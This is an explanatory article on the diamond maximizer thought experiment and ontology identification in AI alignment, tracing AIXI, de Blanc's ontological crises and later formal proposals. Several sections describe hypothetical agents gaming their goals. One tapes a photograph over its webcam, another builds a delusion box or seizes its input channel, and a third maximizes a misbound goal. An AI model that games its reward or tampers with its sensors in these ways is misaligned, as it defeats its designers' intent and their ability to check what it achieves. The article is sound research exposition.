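# Ontology identification and the diamond maximizer

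## The diamond maximizer and the ideas it relies on

The diamond maximizer is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. The task is to describe a computer program that, given practically unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, chose diamond because it has a short, exact chemical definition, so the difficulty that remains doesn't come from a vague goal. A program that acts on the world relies on an internal model of it, and the goal has to refer to diamonds inside that model. The designers don't know in advance what the model will contain, and the program will keep revising it. The ontology identification problem is how to tie the goal to the right things under those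 conditions.

### The task and the definition of diamond

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked for an "unbounded" program, which means the programmer may ignore practical limits on speed and memory. The programmer only has to write the program, but if someone ran it on a large enough physical computer, it would have to produce about as much diamond as any agent physically could. A program that made a few tons of diamond while spending most of its effort on other things would fail.

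The task defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons, and any number of neutrons, held together by the strong force. The atom counts as diamond while it is covalently bonded (by shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. The page originally had "three", until a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked in the comments whether it should be four. Each carbon atom in graphite is bonded to three others, so a maximizer built to the original definition could have met it by making graphite.

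The score applies to the whole history of the universe. For each carbon atom, Yudkowsky takes the total "Minkowskian interval" that the atom spends with four carbon neighbours, which is the time that a clock travelling along with it would show. Observers in relative motion can disagree about how much diamond exists "now", but they agree about the reading on such a clock. Written out, the value of a history h is

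U(h) = Σ_c ∫ B_c(τ) dτ

where c runs over all the carbon atoms in h, τ is time along the atom's own path, and B_c is 1 while the atom has exactly four carbon neighbours and 0 otherwise. A one-carat stone holds roughly 10²² carbon atoms, so it earns roughly 10²² atom-years for every year it lasts. Yudkowsky left the finer points to the reader, such as what exactly counts as a bond in a quantum system. Any exact definition will do, on his account, provided that the highest-scoring arrangement of matter is something people would recognise as diamond.

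### Utility functions, world models and ontologies

The rule U above is a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of that number, meaning its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A plan with a one-in-ten chance of 50 units of diamond, and otherwise none, has an expected value of 5, so the agent prefers a plan that yields 6 for certain.

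To calculate such averages, the agent needs a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will cause. The model might be a set of equations, a simulation, or the learned weights of a neural network. Its ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties it contains. A chemist's model contains atoms and bonds, a forester's contains trees, and a quantum field theorist's contains fields. All three can describe the same hillside, though their ontologies have almost nothing in common. Goals are also stated in terms of an ontology. U refers to nuclei, protons and bonds, so it is undefined for a model that contains none of these.

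An agent never directly observes most of what its model contains. A webcam delivers only pixel values, from which the model infers the stone in front of the camera and the stone's atoms. Statisticians call these inferred, unobserved quantities latent variables. The diamond maximizer's goal is entirely about latent variables, which is a problem because the designers can check what the pixels mean but can't check the rest of the model in the same way.

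MIRI's researchers had been using diamond as their example for some time before Yudkowsky's page appeared. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagined rating a system by how much diamond its surroundings contain after it has acted. This goal is defined in terms of atoms, but the possible worlds in the formal theory they were using are Turing machines (abstract computers) together with a record of inputs and outputs, so it is unclear how to evaluate one in terms of the other. More generally, they asked how to find the ontology of a given set of goals within a world model, and which sorts of model allow this at all. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) raised the same difficulty for a system that learns its goal from labeled examples. The release notice, MIRI's *New report* (2015), is dated 29 January, three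 months before Yudkowsky's page.

### AIXI

Discussions of agents with unlimited computing power usually use AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI builds on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. To predict the next bit in a sequence, Solomonoff's method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the bits. Each program's starting weight halves for every extra bit of its length. A program that predicts a bit wrongly loses its weight, and the forecast for the next bit is a weighted vote of the remaining programs. For example, the programs "alternate forever" and "print ten alternating bits, then only ones" both correctly predict the sequence 0101010101. The method still gives a much higher probability to 0 as the next bit, because "alternate forever" is shorter and so has more weight.

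AIXI adds actions and rewards to Solomonoff induction. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs predicted sense data and a predicted reward, which is a number the agent receives through an input channel. AIXI reweights these programs as data come in. At every step it takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some time horizon, assuming it will keep updating and choosing in the same way. Hutter's introduction to the theory, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents the main idea as replacing the true probabilities of the environment, which ordinary decision theory requires, with Solomonoff's mixture.

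*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes that mixture as AIXI's world model. It also explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights, though AIXI may do badly in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI, because none can complete the sum over all programs, so Hutter's retrospective, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs below a set length and running time. It can be computed, but it needs an enormous amount of computation. Yudkowsky (2015) compared AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of introductory physics, which is unrealistic but which students have to be able to picture before they move on to anything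 more complicated.

AIXI fully specifies how to pursue one kind of goal, maximizing reward, with unlimited computing power. Replacing "reward" with "diamond" in that specification doesn't work, because AIXI's hypotheses are programs that only have to predict the input stream correctly, and nobody knows how to determine an amount of diamond from an arbitrary program that does so.

### The full version and the unreflective version

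Using diamond as the goal is meant to remove the complexity of human values from the problem. Soares gives an example of the trouble this complexity causes. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and posture, and then building an intelligent system to bring about as much of it as possible. The best way to score highly on that goal is to manufacture enormous numbers of animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser, because the score depends on how many things look happy and not on whether they feel anything. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw, which MIRI calls an unforeseen maximum. A diamond goal is supposed to avoid this problem because a system that makes an enormous quantity of diamond has done what was intended.

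If computing power is unlimited, a lack of it can't explain why someone is unable to state a program for a task. Yudkowsky's companion page *unbounded analysis* argues that such a person is confused about what the task involves. Soares and Fallenstein draw a parallel with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play it, because a chess position, unlike a calculation, doesn't dictate the next step. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. No machine can search the whole tree, but after Shannon people knew what a practical chess program was approximating. *Unbounded analysis* concedes that certain mistakes are more likely to slip through with this method, because nobody can run the code.

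Many other problems remain after both simplifications. In the full version, the computer is a physical object in the universe it is filling with diamond, and the agent has to account for that. Yudkowsky lists the "anvil problem," in which an agent that doesn't find itself in its own world model sees no reason to stop an anvil from falling on its head. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI has this defect because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI itself isn't. The agent may also rewrite its own code or build other machines to help it, and its goal has to survive both. How such an agent should learn is also unsolved. Solomonoff's predictor is outside the world and receives observations through a channel. Soares and Fallenstein use "naturalized induction" for the open question of what should replace it when the predictor is part of what it predicts.

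The full version can also meet other agents. If it has to bargain with powerful ones, it needs a decision theory that handles Newcomblike problems, in which the outcome depends on other parties' predictions of a choice or on copies of the chooser. Soares and Fallenstein discuss an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The copy is certain to make the same choice as the agent, but an agent that considers only what its choice physically causes will betray anyway, and so will the copy.

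Such a maximizer also faces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of things it already knows. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a box that contains a Rube Goldberg machine and has two exit chutes. Someone may know every lever in the box and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because they haven't worked it through. Immense computing power doesn't remove this uncertainty when the agent is reasoning about a world that includes itself and perhaps equally powerful rivals. Researchers have made progress on some of these problems since 2015. Genewein and colleagues point to a 2025 extension of AIXI by Meulemans and colleagues, in which the agent is embedded in its environment and can reason about other agents of its kind.

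Yudkowsky's simplified problem excludes all of this by stipulation. The unreflective diamond maximizer runs on a "Cartesian hypercomputer", a machine of unlimited power that sits outside the world and interacts with it only through inputs and outputs. The maximizer doesn't need to find itself in its own model, and it never faces a Newcomblike problem. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that ontology identification is the main remaining difficulty, and he used the unreflective version as its central illustration.

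Yudkowsky's tutorial *ontology identification* separates two things a programmer might not know. The first is where the carbon atoms are in the agent's model, which looks from outside like a mass of ones and zeroes and which the agent may reorganise at any time for efficiency. The tutorial calls this problem binding a goal to an unknown map. The second is what a carbon atom ultimately is, since physics may hold surprises beneath the quarks. In that case the goal has to bind to an unknown territory. Yudkowsky thinks practical designers would probably run into the unknown map first, because an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

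### What the thought experiment is for

The complexity of human values, a common explanation for the difficulty of alignment, is at best an incomplete one if nobody can write the program for diamond either. Yudkowsky wanted the example to show this, and also to show that more computing power doesn't remove the difficulty, since the program is still missing even though the example assumes unlimited computing power.

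Both conclusions rest on the fact that nobody had managed to state the program, which is much weaker evidence than a proof that nobody can. The contrast with AIXI gives the failure some weight. Yudkowsky estimates that, with unlimited computing power, a superintelligent reward seeker would take one page of Python, but nobody had a comparable page for a diamond maximizer. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under the original text that he doubted the diamond problem was much easier than the one people really care about. If he is right, the diamond maximizer is a poor stepping stone to that problem, but the point about simple goals is stronger.

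Later readers have disagreed about what would count as progress. Some have proposed ways to train an AI that might come to care about diamonds to some degree. Soares, in *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, replied that the problem was meant to direct attention instead to how to build a mind that cleanly pursues any one objective. Alex Turner, commenting under *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem*, thinks that "maximize diamonds" is a seriously mistaken choice of subproblem and that unlimited computing is a red herring.

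### De Blanc's ontological crises

The underlying worry predates the diamond example. Soares credits it to de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), a paper from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then named. De Blanc considered an agent whose programmers define its utility function over the states of a model they understand. If the agent later replaces that model with a better one, the old function may have no meaning. For example, an agent with the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature might define temperature by the movement of atoms, then adopt a quantum model that may contain no atoms. In de Blanc's toy case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four locations, and its goal is to be at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then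 it learns that the corridor has five locations. Intuitively it should still go to the right-hand end, though de Blanc allowed that one could argue, with some strain, for stopping one location short. His procedure for translating the goal into the new model gave the intuitive answer, assigning a utility of 1 to the last location and 0 to all the others. He called the procedure ad hoc and hoped that it would start a discussion. The corridor is an easy test because in both models one sensor reading occurs only at the right-hand end, whereas a diamond maximizer with a webcam has no such reading for carbon atoms.

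## Why unlimited computing power does not locate the diamonds

The natural first attempt at a diamond maximizer is to keep AIXI and replace only its reward. The Arbital page *Ontology identification problem* works through this attempt using AIXI-tl, which has a finite list of hypotheses because it limits program length to l bits and running time to t.

### Looking for diamonds inside a program

A diamond-maximizing version of AIXI-tl can still drop the programs that mispredict its webcam input, weight the rest and try out possible actions on each. In ordinary AIXI-tl, every program also outputs a predicted reward, so the agent can pick the action with the highest weighted total. The diamond version needs a predicted amount of diamond instead, which none of the programs outputs.

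The designers could require every program to print an extra number labelled "diamond", but webcam data can correct only predictions about the webcam. Two programs might agree on every present and future pixel while printing very different amounts of diamond. Both would fit the evidence, and the agent's only grounds for preferring one would be that it is shorter.

The amount of diamond therefore has to come from a program's inner workings, which the designers don't know how to interpret. With unlimited computing power they could record the program's entire memory at every step, and the record might contain a model of the room that is accurate down to the atom. According to Arbital, nobody knows what representation the program uses, or how to find in it the diamond that will exist after the agent's next action. One program might keep a list of atoms with their coordinates. Another might store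 the same room as a sum of waves, and a third might compress everything in a way no person has thought of. A rule written for the list of atoms would not find the diamond in the other two.

A program might also contain no representation of a diamond. It only has to predict the pixels correctly, so it can model a stone as a glittering surface without specifying what is inside, at least until someone cuts the stone open on camera. AIXI-tl's time limit makes such shortcuts more likely, because it excludes any program that simulates the room too slowly.

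Arbital also describes an extreme case in which one of AIXI's successful predictors simulates a large universe where a superintelligent civilisation evolves. The program locates this civilisation, passes it the webcam data so far, gives it a motive to forecast the next bits, and prints the forecast. To measure the real diamond from this program, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its thinking and pick out whatever concept resembles "diamond". The civilisation would also need to have already worked out how much diamond there is in AIXI's world. A cruder rule that searched the program's memory for carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours might well find some, but they would be diamonds in the simulated universe rather than in AIXI's world.

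AIXI's hypotheses include such a program, so a rule that works for arbitrary programs has to handle it, whether or not it would be the best predictor in practice. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents an agent that leaves even less to search, because its hypotheses predict returns (totals of future reward) and don't have to predict the environment.

### Why pictures of diamonds are no substitute

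Since the designers understand the pixels, they might define the goal over those instead and have the agent maximize pictures of diamonds. Let a be a plan of action, q a program and w(q) its current weight, and write x(q, a) for the inputs that q predicts if the agent follows the plan. The value of the plan is then

V_input(a) = Σ_q w(q) · f(x(q, a))

where f might count the webcam frames that show a diamond. The goal the designers had in mind is

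V_world(a) = Σ_q w(q) · D(s(q, a))

where s(q, a) is the state of the world according to q, and D is the amount of diamond in that state. Running q gives x(q, a) directly. Nobody has a general way to get s(q, a), or to apply D to it.

The two formulas can rank the same plans in opposite orders. Suppose the agent can either run a diamond press or tape a photograph of a diamond over its camera lens. The press works with probability 0.9. If it works, it produces 10 kilograms of diamond, and a diamond is in view for 80 of the next 100 frames. The photograph always works and puts a diamond in view for 99 of the 100 frames.

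| Plan | Expected frames showing diamond | Expected diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Run the press | 0.9 × 80 = 72 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 kg |
| Tape up the photograph | 99 | 0 kg |

An agent that maximizes V_input tapes up the photograph. Better predictions don't change this, because even if the agent learned to run the press without fail, the press would still earn only 80 frames. AIXI-tl could fill in the middle column by running its programs, but the last column is available only because the example stipulates it. An agent with more options would probably do something more elaborate. According to Arbital, it would likely build a second agent out in the world that seizes the webcam and keeps showing it diamonds.

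In 2011, the computer scientists Ring and Orseau gave this problem a general form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before they arrive. Each action has one part that affects the world and another that is a small program for the box. The program can leave observations unchanged or replace them with anything the agent chooses. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

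Ring and Orseau first considered an agent that maximizes reward on a scale from 0 to 1. If P is the agent's probability that the box exists, using the box is worth more than P, because the box lets the agent set its own reward to 1. Not using it is worth less than 1 − P(1 − r), where r is the average reward the agent expects to get without the box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

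Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is the case closest to the webcam. It scores 1 when its observations meet some condition, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If the shortest convincing sequence of observations takes n steps to fake and the real task takes m steps, the agent uses the box once P, its probability that the box exists, exceeds 2^(n − m). If faking takes 3 steps and the task takes 10, the threshold is 1 in 128, so even a slight suspicion that the box exists is enough. Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of them are full proofs.

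They found that one kind of agent, which seeks knowledge, doesn't keep using the box because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. Such an agent doesn't help with diamonds, since it explores the world and has no reason to fill it with anything in particular.

Placing the agent outside the world, as the unreflective version of the problem does, offers no protection either. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist in the sense that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Its inputs still come from the environment, so its webcam could be taped over even if nothing could tamper with the hypercomputer.

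### Goals over inferred states

People don't generally react to their goals this way. Bill Hibbard, who had proposed the happiness recogniser in 2001, used his dogs as an example. He couldn't see or hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he wanted them to be happy. He was evaluating his mental model of the dogs, which he had inferred from earlier observations, so a film of contented dogs would have been no use to him.

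Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned this into a two-step design. First the agent finds the single most probable model of its environment, q₀, given the history h of its actions and observations. Then it calculates utility from the internal states z that the model might have gone through:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z)

This has the form of V_world, with the model's own states in place of the world's. Hibbard tested it on two toy environments in which the agent can overwrite its sensors. In one, a bit changes to a random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same, and the agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the bit one step ahead. While it observes the bit, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrites its sensor, it loses track of the bit and averages 0.5, so it leaves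 the sensor alone.

The other environment is closer to the diamond problem because the goal concerns something the agent never sees. The environment has three bits, and the sensors show two of them. The goal is to make an action match "the environment variable that is not observed". The agent can infer that a third bit exists because the two visible bits go through a seven-step cycle, and two bits have only four combinations, too few to record the position in that cycle. Since one of the bits flips unpredictably 1% of the time, the agent has to keep its sensors clear to know where it is in the cycle.

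This answers the delusion box, at least in the two examples. Hibbard didn't prove it for a general class of agents, and he pointed out that an agent which has perfectly learned a deterministic world gains nothing by continuing to look. For diamonds, how the agent found the third bit matters more. Hibbard had it search only for models built from true-or-false variables, so the model it learned came with a list of variables, which AIXI-tl's programs don't have. Exactly one variable on the list fitted the description, and Hibbard noted that the description would fail if none or several did.

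Hibbard argued that designers can write the utility function directly if they know the environment completely, as in chess, but that a model-based utility function is impossible if they know nothing about it. The physical world falls in between, so he proposed giving the agent specifications, such as text, images or mathematical descriptions, to match against structures in the model it learns. He did not explain how the matching would work, but pointed to research on recognising people and objects. However, a system can recognise a diamond in a photograph without having found the part of a world model that represents the diamond. The model also has to be right. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

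Alex Mennen proposed a version in 2012 that doesn't restrict the models. In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, he reasoned that the program the world runs on, together with the agent's actions, determines everything that happens. The utility function should therefore take those two things as its arguments. For a fixed plan a, his agent maximizes

Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · U(q, a)

where ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits and the sum runs over the programs that fit the data so far. The formula is well defined for any bounded U, and covering the lens gains nothing if U correctly reports what happens in each program. Mennen treated that as U's job, to compute everything that happens in a given program and decide how desirable it is. For diamond, this is the step that nobody knows how to carry out.

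Mennen was responding to a LessWrong contributor called Anja, whose *universal agents and utility functions* had replaced AIXI's reward with a utility function over the whole record of actions and observations. Anja's follow-up, *save the princess a tale of aixi and utility*, proves that both versions can express the same preferences. Given a utility U_q for each program, one can score a record h by averaging over the programs that might have produced it:

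U(h) = Σ_q w(q | h) · U_q(h)

The resulting agent chooses the same actions as Mennen's. So an agent whose goal is defined over its own record doesn't have to end up taping a photograph over its lens. The record includes the act of taping, and a good enough U would give that plan a score of zero. But the designers need all the U_q before they can write this U, so they need a way to find the diamonds in each program.

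Anja also proved that an agent with a well-specified utility function won't build a delusion box. The proof assumes that the designers have identified every environment in which an action would build one and have assigned that action a utility of zero there. The post's title refers to an example in which less careful designers assign high utility to actions they imagine would rescue a princess, and the agent rescues one by playing Super Mario.

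A commenter under the post raised a problem that would remain even with a correct U_q for every program. If the world is at least as complex as the agent, the agent may have no program that contains the world's true state. The agent then evaluates its goal on approximations selected because they predict its inputs well, and there is no reason to expect them to be accurate about diamond. For example, a program might predict the inputs well but model stones only as glittering surfaces.

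Later formal work has mostly taken some link between the goal and the world as given. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent treats the reward it observes as possibly misleading evidence about a true utility function over world states. It starts out with beliefs about which state each action leads to, so its beliefs and its candidate goals already share a list of states. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) makes the right reward function depend on the environment, and connects it to the agent's history h by

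P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where μ runs over possible environments. The last factor is ordinary inference from data. P(R | μ) states which reward function R is right in each environment, and the designers have to supply it.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) instead defines the reward through experiments. Kosoy begins with a case in which no agent could learn what to do, because two hypotheses predict the same observations whatever the agent does but assign value to different hidden states. To exclude such cases, she allows a reward to depend on a state only through what the agent could observe by acting on it. She proves that, under some mathematical conditions, every such reward function corresponds to an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of what the reward was when the experiment began.

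The agent doesn't have to run the experiment all the time. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maker that uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. Opening the shutter lets the agent see the metal, but also sets off the machinery and ruins the metal's shape. The agent therefore does best to check occasionally while it learns and otherwise leave the paperclips unseen.

A reward of this kind has a value in every ontology because it refers only to actions and observations. To write one for diamond, the designers would have to specify a test that correctly detects diamond in every world the agent might be in. If the test is to look through the webcam, a photograph of a diamond placed over the lens would fool it. Kosoy left open how to translate a goal stated in one ontology, such as carbon atoms and bonds, into such a reward.

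In the most recent general treatment, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) again define utility over the agent's history of actions and observations. They extend AIXI to any continuous utility function over such histories and prove that an optimal policy exists. Much of the paper concerns hypotheses that stop making predictions partway through, which can be interpreted either as a chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that alignment may call for a utility function that users can specify, but a user who wanted diamond would still have to express that goal in terms of actions and observations.

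### The scope of the argument

None of this proves that a diamond maximizer is impossible, even for AIXI-tl. There are fewer than 2^l programs shorter than l bits, and a finite number of plans up to any horizon. If each program has a right answer to how much diamond a plan would produce, then a finite table of those answers exists, and the agent could look up D there. But the designers have no way to tell that table from the wrong ones. Proving that no reasonably short program could generate the table would first require a mathematical definition of how much diamond an arbitrary program contains, which the designers lack.

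The argument therefore shows a gap only in designs that accept any program as a hypothesis and judge it solely by the inputs it predicts. Arbital attributes the gap to treating hypotheses as black boxes with labelled inputs and outputs. A designer can avoid it by restricting the hypotheses, for example to worlds made of atoms or to models with a readable list of objects and causes, but must then ask whether the real world fits the restriction.

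## What happens to a definition over atoms when physics changes

The simplest way to make every hypothesis readable is to allow only hypotheses that contain atoms. Arbital describes such an agent, AIXI-atomic, whose programmers know about atoms but haven't yet discovered nuclei. The agent still fails, even though its programmers can find the diamonds in any of its hypotheses.

### AIXI-atomic

Yudkowsky's deliberately unrealistic example supposes that the agent's world model is a long list of tokens, one for each object. An integer gives each object's type, and carbon atoms are type 6. Each atom's token is followed by a list of the atoms it shares covalent bonds with, so a carbon atom inside a diamond appears as a type-6 object followed by exactly four other type-6 objects. A few lines of code can count these entries in any model written in this format.

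AIXI-atomic's hypotheses all use the format, because they are simulated universes made of classical, indivisible atoms. The agent weights them by the webcam data, as AIXI-tl does with its programs. To evaluate an action, it runs the simulations forward, counts the diamond in each and takes the weighted average. The amount of diamond, which nobody could extract from AIXI-tl's programs, is now easy to calculate.

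The example needs two further assumptions. First, Yudkowsky supposes that the programmers have patched the rules of classical physics, however clumsily, to reproduce everything they have observed so far. The patches are needed because classical physics gets some familiar phenomena wrong. For instance, it implies that a hot object should give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, an error called the ultraviolet catastrophe. Second, he assumes that each simulated universe contains a single hypercomputer, and that the agent knows a fixed function that converts the simulated photons landing on the webcam into the bits the webcam would send. Without this assumption, a universe of atoms doesn't specify where the agent is or which atoms produce its webcam feed. The second assumption sets aside most of the problem of naturalized induction.

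Now suppose that AIXI-atomic runs in the real universe and its webcam shows the results of experiments on nuclei and quantum systems. A physicist would give up the classical theory, but AIXI-atomic can only consider theories of that kind, so it has to find an arrangement of classical atoms that would produce these readings. It could suppose a separate coincidence for every surprising reading, but that explanation would get longer with each new experiment. A computer made of classical atoms and programmed to simulate quantum physics also takes a long description, but one that doesn't have to grow with every experiment, so after enough experiments it is the simpler explanation. Arbital therefore predicts that the agent will conclude it lives in a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows.

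On this hypothesis, everything people see around them, including their diamonds, is data in the giant computer. The token counter counts only type-6 objects in the universe outside the simulation, not simulated diamonds, so the agent chooses its actions for their effects there. For example, if the computer stored a 1 as a carbon atom with four carbon neighbours, the agent might favour actions that filled the computer's memory with ones. Yudkowsky says only that what the agent would do is "not obvious".

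In 2011 the researcher Stuart Armstrong ranked the possible effects of an ontological crisis by danger. Pärnpuu's *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, reproduces his table. Armstrong rated the danger as low if the crisis scrambles the goal so thoroughly that the agent can't influence whether it is met. If the agent can influence whether the scrambled goal is met, he rated the danger as very high, though people may notice the change. The worst case on his list is a goal with a lot of noise added, because that is difficult to detect.

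### Why it ignores the world it lives in

Letting the agent also consider quantum universes doesn't help if its utility function stays the same. The counter finds no type-6 objects in a model made of quantum fields, so it returns the same number for every outcome in that model. A programmer might well set that number to zero, but the argument works for any constant c.

Let ε be the probability that the agent still gives to atomic universes, and let A(a) be the average amount of diamond that plan a would produce across those universes. The expected utility of the plan is

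E(a) = (1 − ε) · c + ε · A(a)

The first term is the same for every plan, so it cancels when the agent compares two of them:

E(a) − E(b) = ε · (A(a) − A(b))

Only atomic universes contribute to the difference. Suppose that ε is one in a billion, and that running a diamond press would produce a one-carat stone in the real world. The stone's 10²² atoms don't enter the calculation. In the atomic universes, running the press would add 3 diamond atoms on average, through some side effect on the giant computer, while flickering the laboratory lights would add 5. With c set to zero, the press has an expected utility of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the lights 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the agent flickers the lights.

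Lowering ε to one in 10⁹⁰ would make both numbers much smaller without changing which is larger. Further evidence for quantum physics can't reduce ε to exactly zero, because a computer made of classical atoms could simulate any computable physics, so some atomic hypothesis would still fit the data. AIXI-atomic has only atomic hypotheses, so its ε equals 1, and it ranks the plans in the same order. An agent behaves identically whether it gives a universe no probability or gives all that universe's outcomes the same utility, so Arbital treats it as an exact metaphor to say that AIXI-atomic cares only about diamond made of fundamental carbon.

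The derivation assumes that the agent's plans do not affect ε, which is reasonable if ε is the probability of a set of physical laws. It also assumes that the utility function does not distinguish between outcomes in the non-atomic universes. Designers could remove this second assumption by writing a utility function for quantum universes too, but first they would have to know that quantum physics was possible and decide what counts as diamond in it.

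Today's designers know about quantum physics, so they needn't repeat this particular mistake. Yudkowsky replies that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something else may lie beneath them. If a design breaks when current physics is incomplete, its designers should at least state prominently that it relies on that physics.

### Utility rebinding

Yudkowsky wanted the agent to do what seems like common sense instead, and conclude that its carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, that the bonds between them are shared electrons, and that its goal now refers to those nuclei and electrons. Getting an agent to do this is called the utility rebinding problem.

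People have handled similar discoveries without much trouble. In 1797 the English chemist Smithson Tennant proved that diamond is pure carbon, according to *Carbon*, a page by CIAAW, the international commission that sets standard atomic weights. People who wanted diamonds could go on wanting the same stones, because they could already identify them without a theory of what they were made of. AIXI-atomic's goal is only the token count, so when the tokens disappear from its model, it has no other information about what the count was for.

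People don't always manage it. Yudkowsky's example is someone who accepts Democritus's claim that in reality there are only atoms and the void, and then can't see where love, free will or even people could fit in. On his account, human desires evolved to attach to the brain's ready-made representations of other people, not to a description of atoms. The person reacts to "mere atoms" much as AIXI-atomic reacts to diamonds made of mere protons and neutrons.

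Pärnpuu argues that rebinding is several problems of different difficulty. In the easiest cases, a bridge law connects a term in the old theory to a term in the new one, as in the molecular theory of heat. Diamonds seem to belong here if "carbon atom" means "nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons". Cases of multiple realizability are harder, because one higher-level thing can have many lower-level forms. Pain in a human and pain in a chimpanzee, for example, may involve different physical states. In the hardest cases, the new theory replaces the old concepts altogether. Following Paul Feyerabend, Pärnpuu gives the example of the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's, after which an agent would have to reinterpret "mass" in any goal that mentioned it. The classification doesn't provide a procedure for rebinding, because even in the easiest cases the agent would have to discover the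 bridge law and recognise that its goal should follow it.

De Blanc's 2011 method was a candidate formula for utility rebinding in models with a finite list of states. It searches for translations in both directions between two models that best preserve what each model predicts. So Yudkowsky overstated the case in 2015 when he wrote that there weren't "any candidate formulas for utility rebinding, period".

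Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* is a later and more ambitious candidate. It describes agents whose hypotheses cover both the physical state of the world and the results of computations. Different hypotheses can use different kinds of physical state. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe is running. An agent whose goal concerns computations can evaluate that goal under any physics, because the list of computations doesn't change with the physics. A commenter discussing *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* wrote that the theory solves ontology identification by asserting that one particular ontology is correct.

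This suits some goals much better than others. As *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) summarises the underlying view, something exists if a particular computation is instantiated anywhere in the universe, in any way. Someone who thinks a mind is a computation may accept that. It looks wrong for diamond, because an accurate computer simulation of a diamond would seem to instantiate the same computation as the stone, and the task was to make real diamond. Candidate methods now exist, but neither of these two gives a rule for translating "carbon atom" from an arbitrary old physics to an arbitrary new one.

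In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski questions the assumption that creates the problem, namely that a rational agent's utility function assigns a number to every complete physical configuration of the universe. Such an agent has to replace the whole domain of its utility function whenever its physics changes. The alternative is to assign values directly to events, such as "there is a diamond on the table", and to require only that the value of each event equal the average value of the more specific events it divides into, weighted by their probabilities. An agent can then have a goal about diamonds before it knows what they are made of.

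The averaging rule doesn't determine how the agent should divide up the value when it learns more. Suppose it values each carbon atom in a diamond at 1, then discovers that about 99% of carbon atoms are carbon-12 and about 1% are the slightly heavier carbon-13. The new values have to satisfy

0.99 · v₁₂ + 0.01 · v₁₃ = 1

Setting both values to 1 satisfies the equation, but so does setting v₁₂ to 0 and v₁₃ to 100, which would produce an agent that values only carbon-13 diamond. The first solution is the common-sense choice, but nothing in the equation singles it out.

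### The definition applied to real chemistry

Applied to atoms that really exist, the definition from the thought experiment gives some odd results.

| Carbon atom | Carbon neighbours | Counts as diamond? | Can the case be stated without nuclear physics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the surface of a diamond | Fewer than four | No | Yes |
| Next to a nitrogen-vacancy defect | Three | No | Yes |
| In lonsdaleite | Four | Yes | Yes |
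| At the centre of a neopentane molecule | Four | Yes | Yes |
| Carbon-13 inside a diamond | Four | Yes | No |
| Carbon-14 inside a diamond | Four, until one of them decays | Yes, until then | No |

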